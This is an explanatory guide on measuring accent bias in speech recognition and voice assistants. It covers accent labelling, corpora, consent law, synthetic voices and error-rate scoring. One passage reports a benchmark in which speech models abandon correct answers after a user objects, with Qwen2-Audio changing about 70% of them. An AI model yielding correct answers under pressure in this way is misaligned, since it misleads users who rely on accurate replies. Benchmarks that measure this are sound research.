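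Prinos and colleagues also checked whether papers described the people who listened to the speech. Thirteen papers never mentioned any listeners, and only one described the accent background of the people who labelled the speech. They argue that a transcriber who doesn't know an accent may write down the wrong words, and that software trained on those transcripts could learn the mistakes, but they did not measure this. Their sample is small, and only six of the papers focused on how well speech recognition works across accents, so the counts include passing remarks as well as careful tests.

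*Everyone has an accent* (Markl and Lai, 2023) surveys 94 papers from the speech conference Interspeech that matched the search term "accented". Of the 66 that dealt with variation between speakers, 37 were about second-language speakers and 15 about first-language speakers. Only 12 named the accent in the title.

Markl and Lai object to the phrase "accented speech" because it implies that other speech has no accent. It also suggests that all foreign accents are alike. A Korean speaker and a Spanish speaker may both speak English more slowly than someone from London, but they will have trouble with different sounds. Researchers disagree about who counts as a "native speaker", and so do the people they recruit, especially in countries where many people grow up with English alongside another language. One study asked listeners to sort voices into "native" (for example, US, UK or Australian),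 "non-native" (for example, Korean, Japanese or Philippine), and several strengths of Indian accent, up to "very thick".

Markl and Lai accept a general term when the finding holds across accents. To show that it does, a tester would need separate results for several accents, so they would have to label each accent specifically first.

### How people describe their own accents

Until mid-2022, contributors to Common Voice could only choose an accent from a list. They can now also describe their accent in their own words. Mozilla tells them that an accent is the way they pronounce words, which can depend on where they have lived and what other languages they speak.

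Reid and Williams studied accent descriptions written by 14,822 contributors to the English collection. They merged different wordings of the same accent, such as about ten versions of "Midwestern United States", and split mixed descriptions into parts. For example, they split "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" into a place (India), a named accent (Received Pronunciation, the upper-class British accent) and a strength ("tinge").

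This left 164 distinct descriptions, of which only 16 came from Mozilla's list. About two-thirds were places: 42 countries, 44 regions within countries, 15 larger regions such as "Eastern European", 10 cities and one other place. The rest included "educated", "sultry" and "pronounced 'r's". People usually played down the strength of their accents, with phrases such as "little bit", though one described a Cantonese accent as "heavy".

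Many of these descriptions came from a single person, so the study is better evidence of their range than of how common each one is. The list probably influenced what people wrote, and nobody checked whether the descriptions matched the recordings. Reid's *Common Voice and accent choice* reports that a later version of the study used a newer English release and found that the same categories also worked for Kiswahili.

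When speakers describe their accents in their own words, there are soon too many labels to fit in a results table. The voice benchmark CavaBench, for example, has 76 self-described accents. Most testers therefore merge labels.

### What grouping can hide

Suppose 100 people each make the same number of requests to the bank's voice assistant and describe their own accents. The tester sorts the descriptions into four groups. The figures here are invented.

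| Own description | Speakers | Requests correct | Group | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General American | 20 | 92% | American | 91% |
| Texan | 10 | 89% | American | 91% |
| London | 15 | 92% | British | 86% |
| Yorkshire | 5 | 86% | British | 86% |
| Glaswegian | 5 | 68% | British | 86% |
| Educated Indian English | 10 | 88% | Indian | 86% |
| Tamil, just a bit | 5 | 82% | Indian | 86% |
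| Dutch, years in London | 10 | 94% | Other | 85% |
| European | 10 | 93% | Other | 85% |
| Yoruba | 5 | 80% | Other | 85% |
| Strong Vietnamese accent | 5 | 56% | Other | 85% |

If the tester publishes only the group scores, the worst result readers see is 85%, six points below the American group. "Other" and "British" have similar scores, even though the Vietnamese speakers in "Other" succeed barely more than half the time and the Dutch and "European" speakers in that group do better than anyone else. The British average similarly hides the Glaswegians' lower score.

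The score for "other" also depends on which speakers happen to take part. With 20 Vietnamese speakers instead of five, it would fall from 85% to about 75%, even though the assistant would perform no worse for anyone.

Real tests use equally broad groups. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), an early paper on speech recognition with neural networks, sorted speakers into American-Canadian, Indian, European and "Commonwealth", which combined British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) merged 14 Common Voice accents into eight because some had only a few hours of recordings. *Vox-Profile* (2025) merged the labels of 11 datasets into one scheme, with regional groups such as South Asia, to use the datasets together.

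These teams had practical reasons for merging groups of speakers. Five Vietnamese speakers may be too few to support a firm conclusion, but merging them with Dutch speakers doesn't show how many would be enough. The tester can instead publish the 56% with the number of speakers beside it, or write "too few to score".

Even careful grouping involves judgement. For EdAcc, a linguist simplified "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English" and replaced vague answers such as "fluent" with a label based on the speaker's history. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* later sorted EdAcc's second-language accents by hand into its own 35 categories. Two scores for the same accent in the same collection may therefore cover different speakers. Testers should decide on the groups before they see any scores, and publish the rule they used to assign each description to a group.

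### The main collections of accented English

A tester can avoid recruiting anyone by using a public collection. The choice depends heavily on what the speakers say.

| Collection | Who speaks | What they say | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | About 3,000 people with a very wide range of first languages | The same 69-word paragraph | Comparing many accents on identical words |
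| L2-ARCTIC | 24 students, four for each of six first languages | About an hour of set sentences each | Close study of pronunciation |
| ALLSSTAR | 102 second-language speakers and 26 first-language speakers of English | Set texts, picture stories and answers to questions | Comparing groups on the same sentences, or one person in two languages |
| EdAcc | People with 51 first languages and over 40 self-described accents | Conversations of 20 to 60 minutes | Testing transcription of natural talk |
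| Common Voice | Online volunteers | Short set texts | Large tests, including tests in many other languages |

The Speech Accent Archive paragraph includes the phrase "six spoons of fresh snow peas" and contains nearly all the sounds of English. It is good for testing transcription, but it contains no question for an assistant to answer. The text has also been public for years, so a recogniser may have learned it. Many accents have very few speakers. In the 2,138 recordings that the *LID Models* team downloaded, only 68 of 200 accents had five or more speakers. Weinberger describes quiet rooms and a fixed distance from the microphone, but Zhao and colleagues report strong background noise in most recordings. *Connecting the Dots* notes that many different researchers made the recordings, which may explain the difference.

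L2-ARCTIC, by contrast, has a lot of speech from few people. Its speakers' first languages are Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. There are only four speakers for each language, so one unusual voice can shift the result for a whole accent. In 2020, Texas A&M University added 26 minutes of short unscripted stories from 22 of the speakers. These had no American speaker for comparison, so one of the researchers behind *Connecting the Dots* recorded a single sample.

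ALLSSTAR's second-language English speakers also recorded material in their first languages, so a tester can check whether a system that fails on someone's English also fails on their first language, such as Korean. The participants all came from the Northwestern University community, according to *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech*.

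EdAcc is the closest of the five to ordinary conversation. But its speakers all say different things, so a difference in performance between two accents may come from the topic, vocabulary or dialect grammar. EdAcc can show how well a system handles these speakers, but it can't isolate the effect of accent.

Common Voice is far bigger, and US accents dominate its English recordings. Developers also train models on it, which may inflate the models' scores. Its contents change with each release, so a result needs a version number.

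OpenSLR83 suits regional British accents better than any of these. It contains recordings of volunteers from Scotland, Wales, Ireland and three parts of England reading set sentences. However, all its Irish speakers are men, so comparing them with a mixed group would not separate the effect of accent from that of sex.

### Consent, pay and the law

None of these collections focuses on banking requests, so a tester who wants recordings of questions like "How much have I spent in the last sixty days?" will probably have to make them. In the EU, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data under Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The tester needs a legal basis under Article 6 for using it, such as consent, which the speaker can withdraw at any time under Article 7.

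Stricter rules can apply if the tester uses voices to identify people. Article 4 defines biometric data as the result of specific technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A tester who computes voiceprints to catch people who sign up twice is identifying them by voice, which scoring transcripts doesn't require.

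Article 9 also covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. An accent label such as "Hmong", which one Common Voice contributor used, could reveal that origin even without a voiceprint.

In the US, the law varies by state. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 includes voiceprints in its definition of biometric identifiers but doesn't list ordinary recordings. Under the act, a private company must get a person's written release before collecting their voiceprint, and must tell them in writing why and for how long the voiceprint will be used.

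Even without a name, a speaker's birthplace, age, first language and years abroad may together identify them, especially in a small community. Reid and Williams also warn that detailed labels could help someone build software for police or call centres that sorts people by accent. They judged that the labels' value for detecting bias outweighed this risk. A tester can reduce the risk by publishing scores for narrow groups while restricting access to the speakers' individual answers.

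Agreeing to be recorded is different from agreeing to have the recording published, and the difference matters because a request to withdraw is hard to honour after publication. The Accent Collective's *Research Methods* describes collecting both consent to take part and a release to use the recordings, with approval from a university ethics board. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, for example, is available under CC-0, which lets anyone copy and reuse the recordings. A tester who publishes on such terms can delete the original but not every copy, and should explain this to speakers before recording starts.

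People whose speech is taken from the internet may not have agreed to its use in a test. Tu and colleagues used material under Creative Commons licences and removed samples containing personally identifiable information. Such a licence covers copyright, but it doesn't show that a guest in someone else's video consented to a speech test.

Tu and colleagues also say they paid their annotators fairly, but they don't mention paying the speakers. Payment affects who can take part, since volunteers need time to spare. Paying speakers for their time avoids a bias that paying per accepted recording can create. If the reviewer finds Glaswegian hard to follow, for example, Glaswegians may have to record more sentences for the same money.

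## Recording people or generating voices

A tester who can't recruit or pay enough speakers can generate the voices with software. Either way, the tester first has to turn each written item into words a person could say.

### Making written items speakable

Software that reads text aloud has to guess how to say symbols, abbreviations and blanks. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran into this when they built BiasInEar, a spoken version of a multiple-choice knowledge test in English, Chinese and Korean. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* they show how they rewrote such items and what the software made of the raw text:

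| Written item | Rewritten for speech | Software reading the raw text |
|---|---|---|
| Σ<sub>v∈V</sub> degree(v) | "the sum over lowercase v in uppercase V of degree of v" | "the sum of the degrees of all vertices in V is v" |
| I. GATT; II. IMF. | "Roman numeral one, General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade", and so on | "One GATT two I M F" |
| H2PO4- | "Dihydrogen phosphate" | "H two P O four minus" |
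| A sentence ending in a blank | Says "blank" | Stops before the blank |

The software turned the formula into the false statement that the sum equals v. In the second item, "one" and "two" sound like quantities but are labels, which the answer options may refer to ("I only").

Wei and colleagues had a language model do the rewriting. Its instructions were to expand abbreviations according to the subject of the question (in chemistry, "Na" becomes "sodium"), read brackets aloud only if they affect the meaning, and never guess what belongs in a blank. The team then checked the results and corrected errors in 1% of the English texts, 4.7% of the Chinese and 4% of the Korean.

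Rewriting an item for speech can also make it easier. For example, a chemistry question may partly test whether the model recognises H2PO4-, but the spoken version names the substance. The typed condition V will show this effect if it uses the rewritten words.

The alternative is to drop such items, as C3T's developers did. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a report on a speech model, describes a similar filter that also covers tables and web addresses. Wei and colleagues object that this kind of filtering excludes questions on science and mathematics. That matters for a general test of knowledge but not for a bank's test, since its customers don't read out formulas. A bank's items can still be ambiguous when read aloud. One voice may read "03/04" as the third of April and another as March the fourth, and "£12.50" can be "twelve fifty" or "twelve pounds fifty". If the tester spells out the words, every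 speaker and generated voice says the same thing.

The audio needs checking too. Wei and colleagues transcribed each clip with two speech recognisers and kept the lower error rate. About 91% of the English clips had no errors. People then listened to a sample of the others and judged 81 of 98 English clips fully correct, so most of the apparent faults came from the recognisers. In a test of accents, deleting every clip that software can't transcribe may remove the recordings that show an accent gap, so a person has to decide which clips to delete.

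### Synthetic, read and spontaneous speech

| Source of audio | Cost | Control over wording | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech | Low, and more items add little | Nearly complete | Fluent and clean, but the accent may be wrong |
| People reading aloud | Rises with every speaker and item | High, apart from slips | Real accents, but tidier than ordinary talk |
| People talking freely | Highest, since someone also has to transcribe and check | Low | Closest to a real call |

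Synthetic speech saves a lot of money and work. BiasInEar contains 70.8 hours of audio in seven accents, and Wei and colleagues spent less than $550 on generating it and testing Google's models. Recording the same material would have required a man and a woman for each accent, each reading 2,000 clips.

Synthetic speech also lets researchers compare accents in the same voice, which few people could do themselves. Wei and colleagues used the same two voices, one male and one female, for every accent by telling the software which accent to use. In principle this changes the accent without changing the speaker, but the result depends on how well the software follows the instruction.

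Spontaneous speech is the hardest kind to produce in a controlled way. For *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), 47 people held 452 conversations with speech models. Many worked from a rough plan that they had to put into their own words. The recordings therefore include hesitations, background noise and people changing their minds, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six."

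Gosai and colleagues then used Whisper to transcribe the speakers in 385 of these conversations and had a synthetic voice read out the transcripts. When the models answered in writing, they all scored higher with the synthetic voice, by an average of 7.5% of their original score. Most gains were small. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 55.6% to 56.6%, a gain of four conversations, while OpenAI's GPT Realtime rose from 24.2% to 29.4%. Scores rose by more than the average on conversations in which speakers corrected themselves. When the models answered aloud, they did slightly worse with the synthetic voice, and Gosai and colleagues don't know why.

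Comparing spontaneous speech with a synthetic reading of its transcript changes the delivery as well as the voice, because the transcript can lose hesitations and unclear words. Having people read the same transcripts aloud would separate these effects. The difference between people talking and people reading would show the effect of spontaneous delivery, and the difference between human and synthetic reading would show the effect of the generator.

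Synthetic voices are weakest where the answer depends on tone. For *MultiVox* (2025), ten people rated 100 recordings by voice actors and versions of them from two speech generators. The actors scored 4.6 out of 5 for how well the voice conveyed the intended quality, compared with 3.1 for ElevenLabs and 2.4 for CosyVoice.

### How many recordings a synthetic set is worth

In *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, the researchers put a number on how well synthetic speech can stand in for recordings. They took 507 recordings from Common Voice and had software read the same sentences, so that each synthetic clip had a human twin. They then brought the synthetic clips closer to the originals in steps:

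- a stock voice that comes with the software
- the stock voice nearest in pitch to the real speaker
- a clone of the real speaker, based on a different recording
- the clone with the original's recording conditions added, such as background noise and MP3 compression
- the same clone at the real speaker's pace

Six speech recognisers transcribed the clips, and 19 did so in a second round. For each version Tuncer and colleagues calculated its "worth", the number n for which

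E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W<sub>syn</sub> − W|

W is a recogniser's word error rate on all the real recordings, and W<sub>syn</sub> is its rate on the synthetic set. The right-hand side is the size of the difference between them. Ŵ(n) is the rate on n real recordings drawn at random, and E means the average over many such draws. Ŵ(n) is usually far from W when n is only a handful, but close to it when n is a few hundred. The worth of the synthetic set is the number of real recordings that would give an error rate equally far from W, on average.

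| Version (507 clips each) | Worth with 6 recognisers | Worth with 19 |
|---|---|---|
| XTTS-v2, stock voice | 9 | 10 |
| XTTS-v2, clone | 32 | 60 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 56 | 66 |
| Chatterbox, clone | 21 | 23 |
| Chatterbox, clone with recording conditions | 122 | 70 |
| VoxCPM2, clone | 3 | 4 |
| The real recordings themselves | 251 | 309 |

(Even the real recordings are worth fewer than 507, because Tuncer and colleagues could only use sentences for which they found a second recording of what seemed to be the same speaker, so the set isn't a random sample.)

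Tuncer and colleagues describe the result as a rise from about 10 recordings to between 70 and 122, but this compares the stock voice of one generator, XTTS-v2, with clones from another, Chatterbox. Chatterbox's stock voice was already worth 66 recordings with 19 recognisers, and its best clones were worth 70, so much of the rise came from switching generators. The figure of 122 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 49 to 239. The case for cloning is stronger on VoxForge, another collection of Turkish recordings, where Chatterbox's stock voice was worth 8 recordings, its clones 52, and its clones with recording conditions added 54.

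A synthetic set can match the overall error rate of real speech without matching which sentences are hardest to recognise. Tuncer and colleagues measured this second kind of match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the real and synthetic versions put the sentences in the same order of difficulty and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Cloning raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for Chatterbox and from 0.50 to 0.62 for VoxCPM2. Yet the VoxCPM2 clones were worth only three recordings, because they were far too easy to recognise, with error rates about 10 points lower than for the real speakers. Adding the recording conditions brought the error rate closer to the real one when the synthetic speech was too easy, but made the speech too hard when it was already hard enough.

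Synthetic speech was better for comparing systems than for finding individual faults. The six recognisers ranked in the same order on every Chatterbox version of the Common Voice sentences as on the real recordings. With the XTTS-v2 stock voice, however, 24% of the results were false alarms, in which a recogniser made an error on the synthetic sentence but none on the real recording.

For anyone who wants to replace recordings, Tuncer and colleagues recommend cloning the speakers in a small real sample and using that sample to choose the generator. The tester should add recording conditions only if the synthetic speech is still easier than the real speech. They ask testers who publish results from synthetic speech to report:

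- the generator, the voices and whether they are clones
- a small set of real recordings from the same kind of use
- how far the synthetic and real speech agree on the ranking of systems, with an interval
- the difference in word error rate for each system
- agreement on which sentences are hard, and the rate of false alarms
- the worth of the synthetic set

The study covers read Turkish and speech recognition, and it doesn't compare accents. A synthetic set could be worth many recordings on average and still misstate an accent gap. Suppose the synthetic voices raise a system's score by g<sub>S</sub> points in the comparison accent and by g<sub>A</sub> points in another accent, compared with human speakers. Then:

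synthetic accent gap = (S + g<sub>S</sub>) − (A + g<sub>A</sub>) = (S − A) − (g<sub>A</sub> − g<sub>S</sub>)

If the generator makes both accents easier by the same amount, the two errors cancel and the test measures the gap between the accents correctly. If it softens the harder accent, it makes that accent easier by a larger amount than the other, and the test understates the gap.

### A check in which human and synthetic voices agreed

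*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its benchmark, SYAUDIO, tests whether speech models give up correct answers when a user objects, and uses a synthetic voice for some questions. To check that voice, the researchers had three people record 100 arithmetic word problems.

GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview solved 95 of the problems with the synthetic voice and 95, 95 and 97 with the three human voices. Qwen2-Audio, a weaker model, solved 47 with the synthetic voice and 49, 51 and 47 with the human voices. After an objection, Qwen2-Audio changed 70% of its correct answers with the synthetic voice and between 67% and 73% with the human voices.

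This doesn't contradict Tuncer and colleagues, since a model can get a sum right despite an error in a small word, whereas word error rate counts every error. It is decent evidence that the synthetic voice didn't distort this test. But we can learn little from it about accents, which Yao and colleagues leave to future work. The prompts listed four possible answers in writing, so a model that misheard "sixty" as "sixteen" might get a total that wasn't listed and revise it. The stronger model also scored so close to full marks that the effect of a harder voice would be difficult to detect. With only 100 problems, a gap of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

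Even perfect agreement would show only that the generator is accurate for the kind of voice checked. If all the speakers have the comparison accent, the tester learns that g<sub>S</sub> is close to zero but learns nothing about g<sub>A</sub>.

To check the effect of accent, Wei and colleagues cloned the voices of one American, one British and one Indian speaker, and found much the same pattern as with their original synthetic voices. However, this compares one kind of synthetic speech with another, so a fault common to both would go unnoticed. There are signs of such a fault in other work. VoiceBench's developers saw smaller drops with generated accents than with real ones, and the University of Washington study of job candidates found larger disparities with human voices than with synthetic ones.

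### Whether generated accents are accurate

Some synthetic voices don't have the accent on their label. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested stock voices from the companies Speechify and ElevenLabs in 2024. They asked 250 people to name the accent of each voice without telling them that the label matched their own accent. The figures show how often listeners agreed with the label:

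| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Most listeners who disagreed heard an American or British voice. A tester who used the ElevenLabs voices to compare American and Indian accents would probably have found almost no gap, because both sets of voices sounded American or British. The "African" figures are harder to interpret, since a Nigerian listener might reasonably reject a Kenyan voice. Both companies' products have probably changed since 2024, but an accent label still isn't evidence that a voice has that accent.

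Cloning a real speaker's voice works better, though not perfectly. Michel and colleagues also cloned the voices of 26 people, using Speechify and ElevenLabs, and played them the results. Several said Speechify flattened their accent or gave them the wrong one. ElevenLabs did better, but some found it exaggerated their accent.

More recent systems still lose some of the accent. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 listeners compared clones from 15 open systems with real recordings in ten accents, including Scottish, Welsh and South African. For how well the accent matched another recording of the same speaker, real recordings scored 4.68 out of 5 and the clones scored between 3.36 and 4.48. Several systems beat the real recordings on naturalness, so a clone can sound natural even when its accent is slightly wrong. Nearly all the accents come from places where most people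 grow up speaking English, so the study provides little evidence about how well the systems clone second-language speakers.

The most direct evidence on g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>S</sub> comes from Mandarin. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers with standard accents and 20 with heavy regional accents. Listeners from other regions found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for the accented speakers. They also thought the accented clones sounded less like the people they copied, at least for two of the three systems. Both results would follow if cloning weakens the accent.

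If speech recognition systems respond as these listeners did, a test built from such clones would understate the accent gap. But Yang and colleagues tested people, not speech recognition systems, and their two groups of speakers came from different collections. The accented recordings were taken from conversations, so a clone that read the same words neatly could be easier to follow for reasons unrelated to accent.

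### Who should judge the accent

Software can't yet replace listeners in judging cloned voices. Yang and colleagues measured how far each clone was from its speaker with five models that turn a voice into a list of numbers. After they adjusted for how much each speaker's own recordings varied, this distance showed no difference between standard and accented speakers, although listeners heard one. Huang and colleagues found that a similar measure agreed well with listeners about which cloning systems preserved accents best (a correlation of 0.90), but poorly about individual clips (0.34). A tester could therefore use it to shortlist generators, but not to decide which clips to keep.

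Naturalness scores are misleading for that purpose because they penalise real accents. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) had 320 people rate clips of Americans and Japanese learners of English. On the clips that were human recordings with only the noise removed, native English speakers gave the Americans 4.28 out of 5 for naturalness and the Japanese speakers 2.75. UTMOS, a popular program that predicts such ratings, also scored the Americans higher. A tester who kept only the clips rated most natural would discard the strongest accents first.

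The gap between American and Japanese speakers depended on the wording of the question and on who was listening. When Onda and colleagues asked how human the speech sounded, the gap fell from 1.53 to 1.06 points among English listeners and from 0.90 to 0.35 among Japanese listeners, who know the accent well.

Recruiting listeners who know the accent therefore makes sense, as does asking about the accent separately from the sound quality. In the study by Huang and colleagues, listeners who shared a speaker's accent rated the accent match more generously, even for real recordings, so their scores still need a baseline. If the tester mixes unlabelled human recordings in with the clones, each panel's scores for the real speech will provide one.

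### Using synthetic speech with a human check

Suppose the bank has 1,000 items and can afford to record people reading 100 of them. It could proceed as follows.

1. Write every item out in words, including dates and amounts. Ask someone who hasn't seen the written version to listen to each one and answer it.

2. Pick the 100 items at random. Record several people reading them in the comparison accent and in each of the other accents, with the same equipment. Ask each person for a few requests in their own words too, which will show whether reading aloud has made the speech unusually tidy. Nobody has established how small the human set can safely be. Tuncer and colleagues leave that question open, and say that a study like theirs needs several hundred sentences.

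3. Ask the speakers for separate permission to clone their voices, since agreeing to a recording isn't agreeing to a copy that can say anything. Then generate all 1,000 items in the cloned voices, and process the audio for every accent in the same way.

4. Play a mixture of human and synthetic clips to listeners who know the accent. Ask them to name the accent and to rate how well each clone matches its speaker. If a generator loses the accent, replace the generator. Picking out its few best clips would leave an unrepresentative set.

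5. Run each AI system on the human and synthetic versions of the same 100 items and compare the accent gaps, then run it on the full synthetic set.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Audio | Comparison accent | Glasgow accent | Accent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 100 items | 82% | 72% | 10 points |
| Clones, same 100 items | 84% | 79% | 5 points |
| Clones, all 1,000 items | 83% | 77% | 6 points |

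On the shared items the clones hide half the gap. The bank can use that difference to correct the result from the full set:

corrected gap = 6 + (10 − 5) = 11 points

This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, the statistical method behind Tuncer and colleagues' idea of worth. It uses many cheap measurements for coverage and a few expensive ones to correct their average error. The correction is only as reliable as the human recordings behind it, and it has to be recalculated for each accent and AI system. If the correction varies a lot between speakers, the bank should publish the 10-point human result as its finding and use the clones only to decide which items to record next.

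## Scoring transcripts of accented speech

Once the bank has its recordings, it can run a speech recogniser on them and score the transcripts. Scoring has five steps: make a reference transcript, normalise both transcripts, align them, count the errors and average the results. A choice at any step can create or hide an accent gap.

### Making the reference transcript

When people read set sentences, the easiest reference to use is the script. But if the script has "sixty", the speaker misreads it as "sixteen", and the recogniser correctly writes "sixteen", the scoring software counts an error. If people reading in a second language make more of these slips, their accent gap will look larger than it is. Transcripts that come with a collection can be wrong too. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), Kacprzak and Fraś dropped two recordings from a small set of Polish parliamentary speeches because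 the transcripts didn't match the audio. Someone therefore has to listen to every recording and correct the reference to match what the person said.

Many testers save time on unscripted speech by correcting a recogniser's output. For *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), Harrington, Wormald and Buckley took turns correcting the output of CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, on about five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. They still missed several of its errors in the early rounds. Reading a wrong word can prime a listener to hear it. Each missed error then counts as a correct word, so careless checking may inflate scores most for the accent with the most errors.

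Harrington and colleagues also found 69 stretches of speech that they couldn't make out. The recogniser produced text for 57 of them, with no indication that the text was uncertain. The researchers left all 69 out of the scoring, which is reasonable when nobody knows what was said. But this may leave out an accent's hardest speech, as with the clips that GigaSpeechBench's annotators discarded.

Dialect grammar causes a different problem, because transcribers may "correct" it. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English. Linguists who knew the dialect made one, and commercial transcribers made the others. When one human transcript was scored against another, as if a machine had produced it, the WER was between 10% and 20%. The scores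 of two recognisers changed by up to 5 points depending on which transcript was the reference.

Heuser and colleagues found that the largest group of differences involved fillers and repetitions, and the next largest involved dialect grammar. The transcription company Rev tells its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions", which may explain why some of them standardised what they heard.

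If a speaker says "they was" and the reference transcript says "they were", a recogniser that writes "they was" gets an error. If the reference keeps "they was", a recogniser that writes "they were" gets the error instead. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances and found higher error rates where speakers left out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". A recogniser that writes "She is happy" adds one word to a two-word reference, which gives a WER of 50%. That error probably wouldn't matter in a bank's transcripts, but it might in a court's. It is best to transcribe the grammar as spoken and report standardised grammar separately from other differences.

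### Scoring against several references

McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, had people transcribe the same audio both verbatim, keeping every "um" and repetition, and with light edits for readability. On 16 hours of American podcasts, OpenAI's transcription service had a WER of 11.21% against the verbatim version, 9.62% against the edited one and 5.45% when the scoring software accepted either version wherever the two differed. Around half of its apparent errors were therefore differences in style. Deleting fillers and repetitions by rule lowered the verbatim WER only to 9.23%.

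The second reference also changed the ranking on ten hours of company earnings calls, whose speakers had many different English accents:

| Recogniser | WER, verbatim reference | WER, edited reference | WER, either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% |
| Rev, verbatim setting | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% |
| Rev, edited setting | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% |

With a single reference, Rev won whenever its setting matched the style. With both, OpenAI won. (McNamara and colleagues work for Rev, so they had no obvious interest in this result.)

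The table also shows that a tester could easily create a false accent gap by taking the comparison accent from a collection with edited transcripts and the other accent from one with verbatim transcripts. OpenAI's WER could then differ by nearly 7 points even if the model transcribed both accents equally well.

Extra reference transcripts cost money, and each one can lead to real errors being accepted along with differences in style. If a transcriber and the recogniser mishear a word in the same way, the mistake counts as correct. But extra references help a great deal when a dialect has no standard spelling. In *WERd* (2017), a recogniser for dialectal Arabic had an error rate of between 40% and 50% against single references and 25.3% against five together.

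Which reference to use sometimes depends on the purpose of the transcript. A speech therapist needs a record of repeated sounds that a bank can ignore. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 recognisers on people who stutter. One NVIDIA model ranked first when the reference recorded every repeated sound, and fifth when it recorded only what the speaker meant to say. The same choice arises for second-language speakers who hesitate or restart sentences. If the reference is verbatim, a recogniser that drops every "um" will score worse on them than on fluent speakers.

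### Normalising both texts

Normalisation can change a score more than most software improvements do. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average WER of 21.83% on raw text. Ignoring capitals and punctuation lowered it to 11.29%, and further rules, mostly those OpenAI published with Whisper, lowered it to 10.16%.

Many testers use the Whisper rules, which handle some numbers badly. Kacprzak and Fraś found that the rules turn "twelve twenty-five" into "1225" but "12:25" into "12 25". If the reference is "It's twelve twenty-five", the correct transcript "It's 12:25" therefore gets a WER of 66%. The rules also delete the "mm" in "0.01 mm", apparently because they treat "mm" as a hesitation.

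Number formats can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś used Whisper to transcribe English parliamentary speech, once normally, which produced mostly digits, and once with a prompt that made it write numbers as words, as the reference did. Without rules to standardize number formats, the prompted version had a slightly lower error rate, at 8.38% against 8.46%. When the researchers applied such rules to both the reference and the transcripts, normal Whisper had the lower error rate, at 7.87% against 8.36%.

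If every speaker says the same sentences, these faults should affect all accents about equally, unless the recogniser writes "60" for some speakers and "sixty" for others. In a test where people talk freely, the accent whose speakers mention more dates and prices will look worse. A tester can catch most of these faults by reading a random sample of the counted errors for each accent.

The choice of rules can also favour one company's product. OpenAI's researchers introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), where they acknowledged that they had developed their rules alongside the model and might have fitted them to its style of transcription. On three of their test sets, these rules lowered Whisper's error rate significantly more than an independent set did.

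### Aligning the texts and counting errors

One misheard word can become several errors when the scoring software lines up the two texts. Harrington and colleagues give the example of "summer's", which the recogniser transcribed as "some of us". WER counts this as one substitution and two insertions. Similarly, the place name "Barnoldswick" became "battles were considered". An accent whose misheard words tend to come out as short phrases will therefore have a higher WER than one whose misheard words come out as single words. To avoid this, Harrington and colleagues counted each such phrase as one error.

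WER also treats a near miss like a complete miss. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared sounds as well as words. If someone says "caught" and the recogniser writes "cot", the word is wrong but two of its three sounds match. The sound-based error rates were 42% to 54% lower than WER because the measure uses a smaller unit, not because the recognisers made fewer mistakes. Comparing sounds can still help to find the vowels that recognisers get wrong. The study tested systems from 2022 on 16 speakers reading word lists.

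Occasionally the alignment itself fails. In McNamara and colleagues' test on earnings calls, NVIDIA's Canary had a WER of 8.26% against the edited reference and 15.69% when either reference would do. With a perfect alignment this is impossible, because accepting more answers can't add errors:

WER<sub>either</sub> ≤ min(WER<sub>verbatim</sub>, WER<sub>edited</sub>)

Canary's transcript of one file contained a large amount of invented text, and the alignment software, which uses shortcuts to save time, failed to find the best match. Without that file, the combined score was 6.71%. If a test has only a few long recordings per accent, one failure like this could produce a gap between the accents' scores.

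### Averaging across groups

The usual way to get a single score is to add up the errors in all the recordings and divide by the total number of words. Here is an invented test of two recognisers in which 5% of the words come from speakers with a Glasgow accent:

| | Comparison accent, 9,500 words | Glasgow accent, 500 words | All 10,000 words | Mean of the two accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
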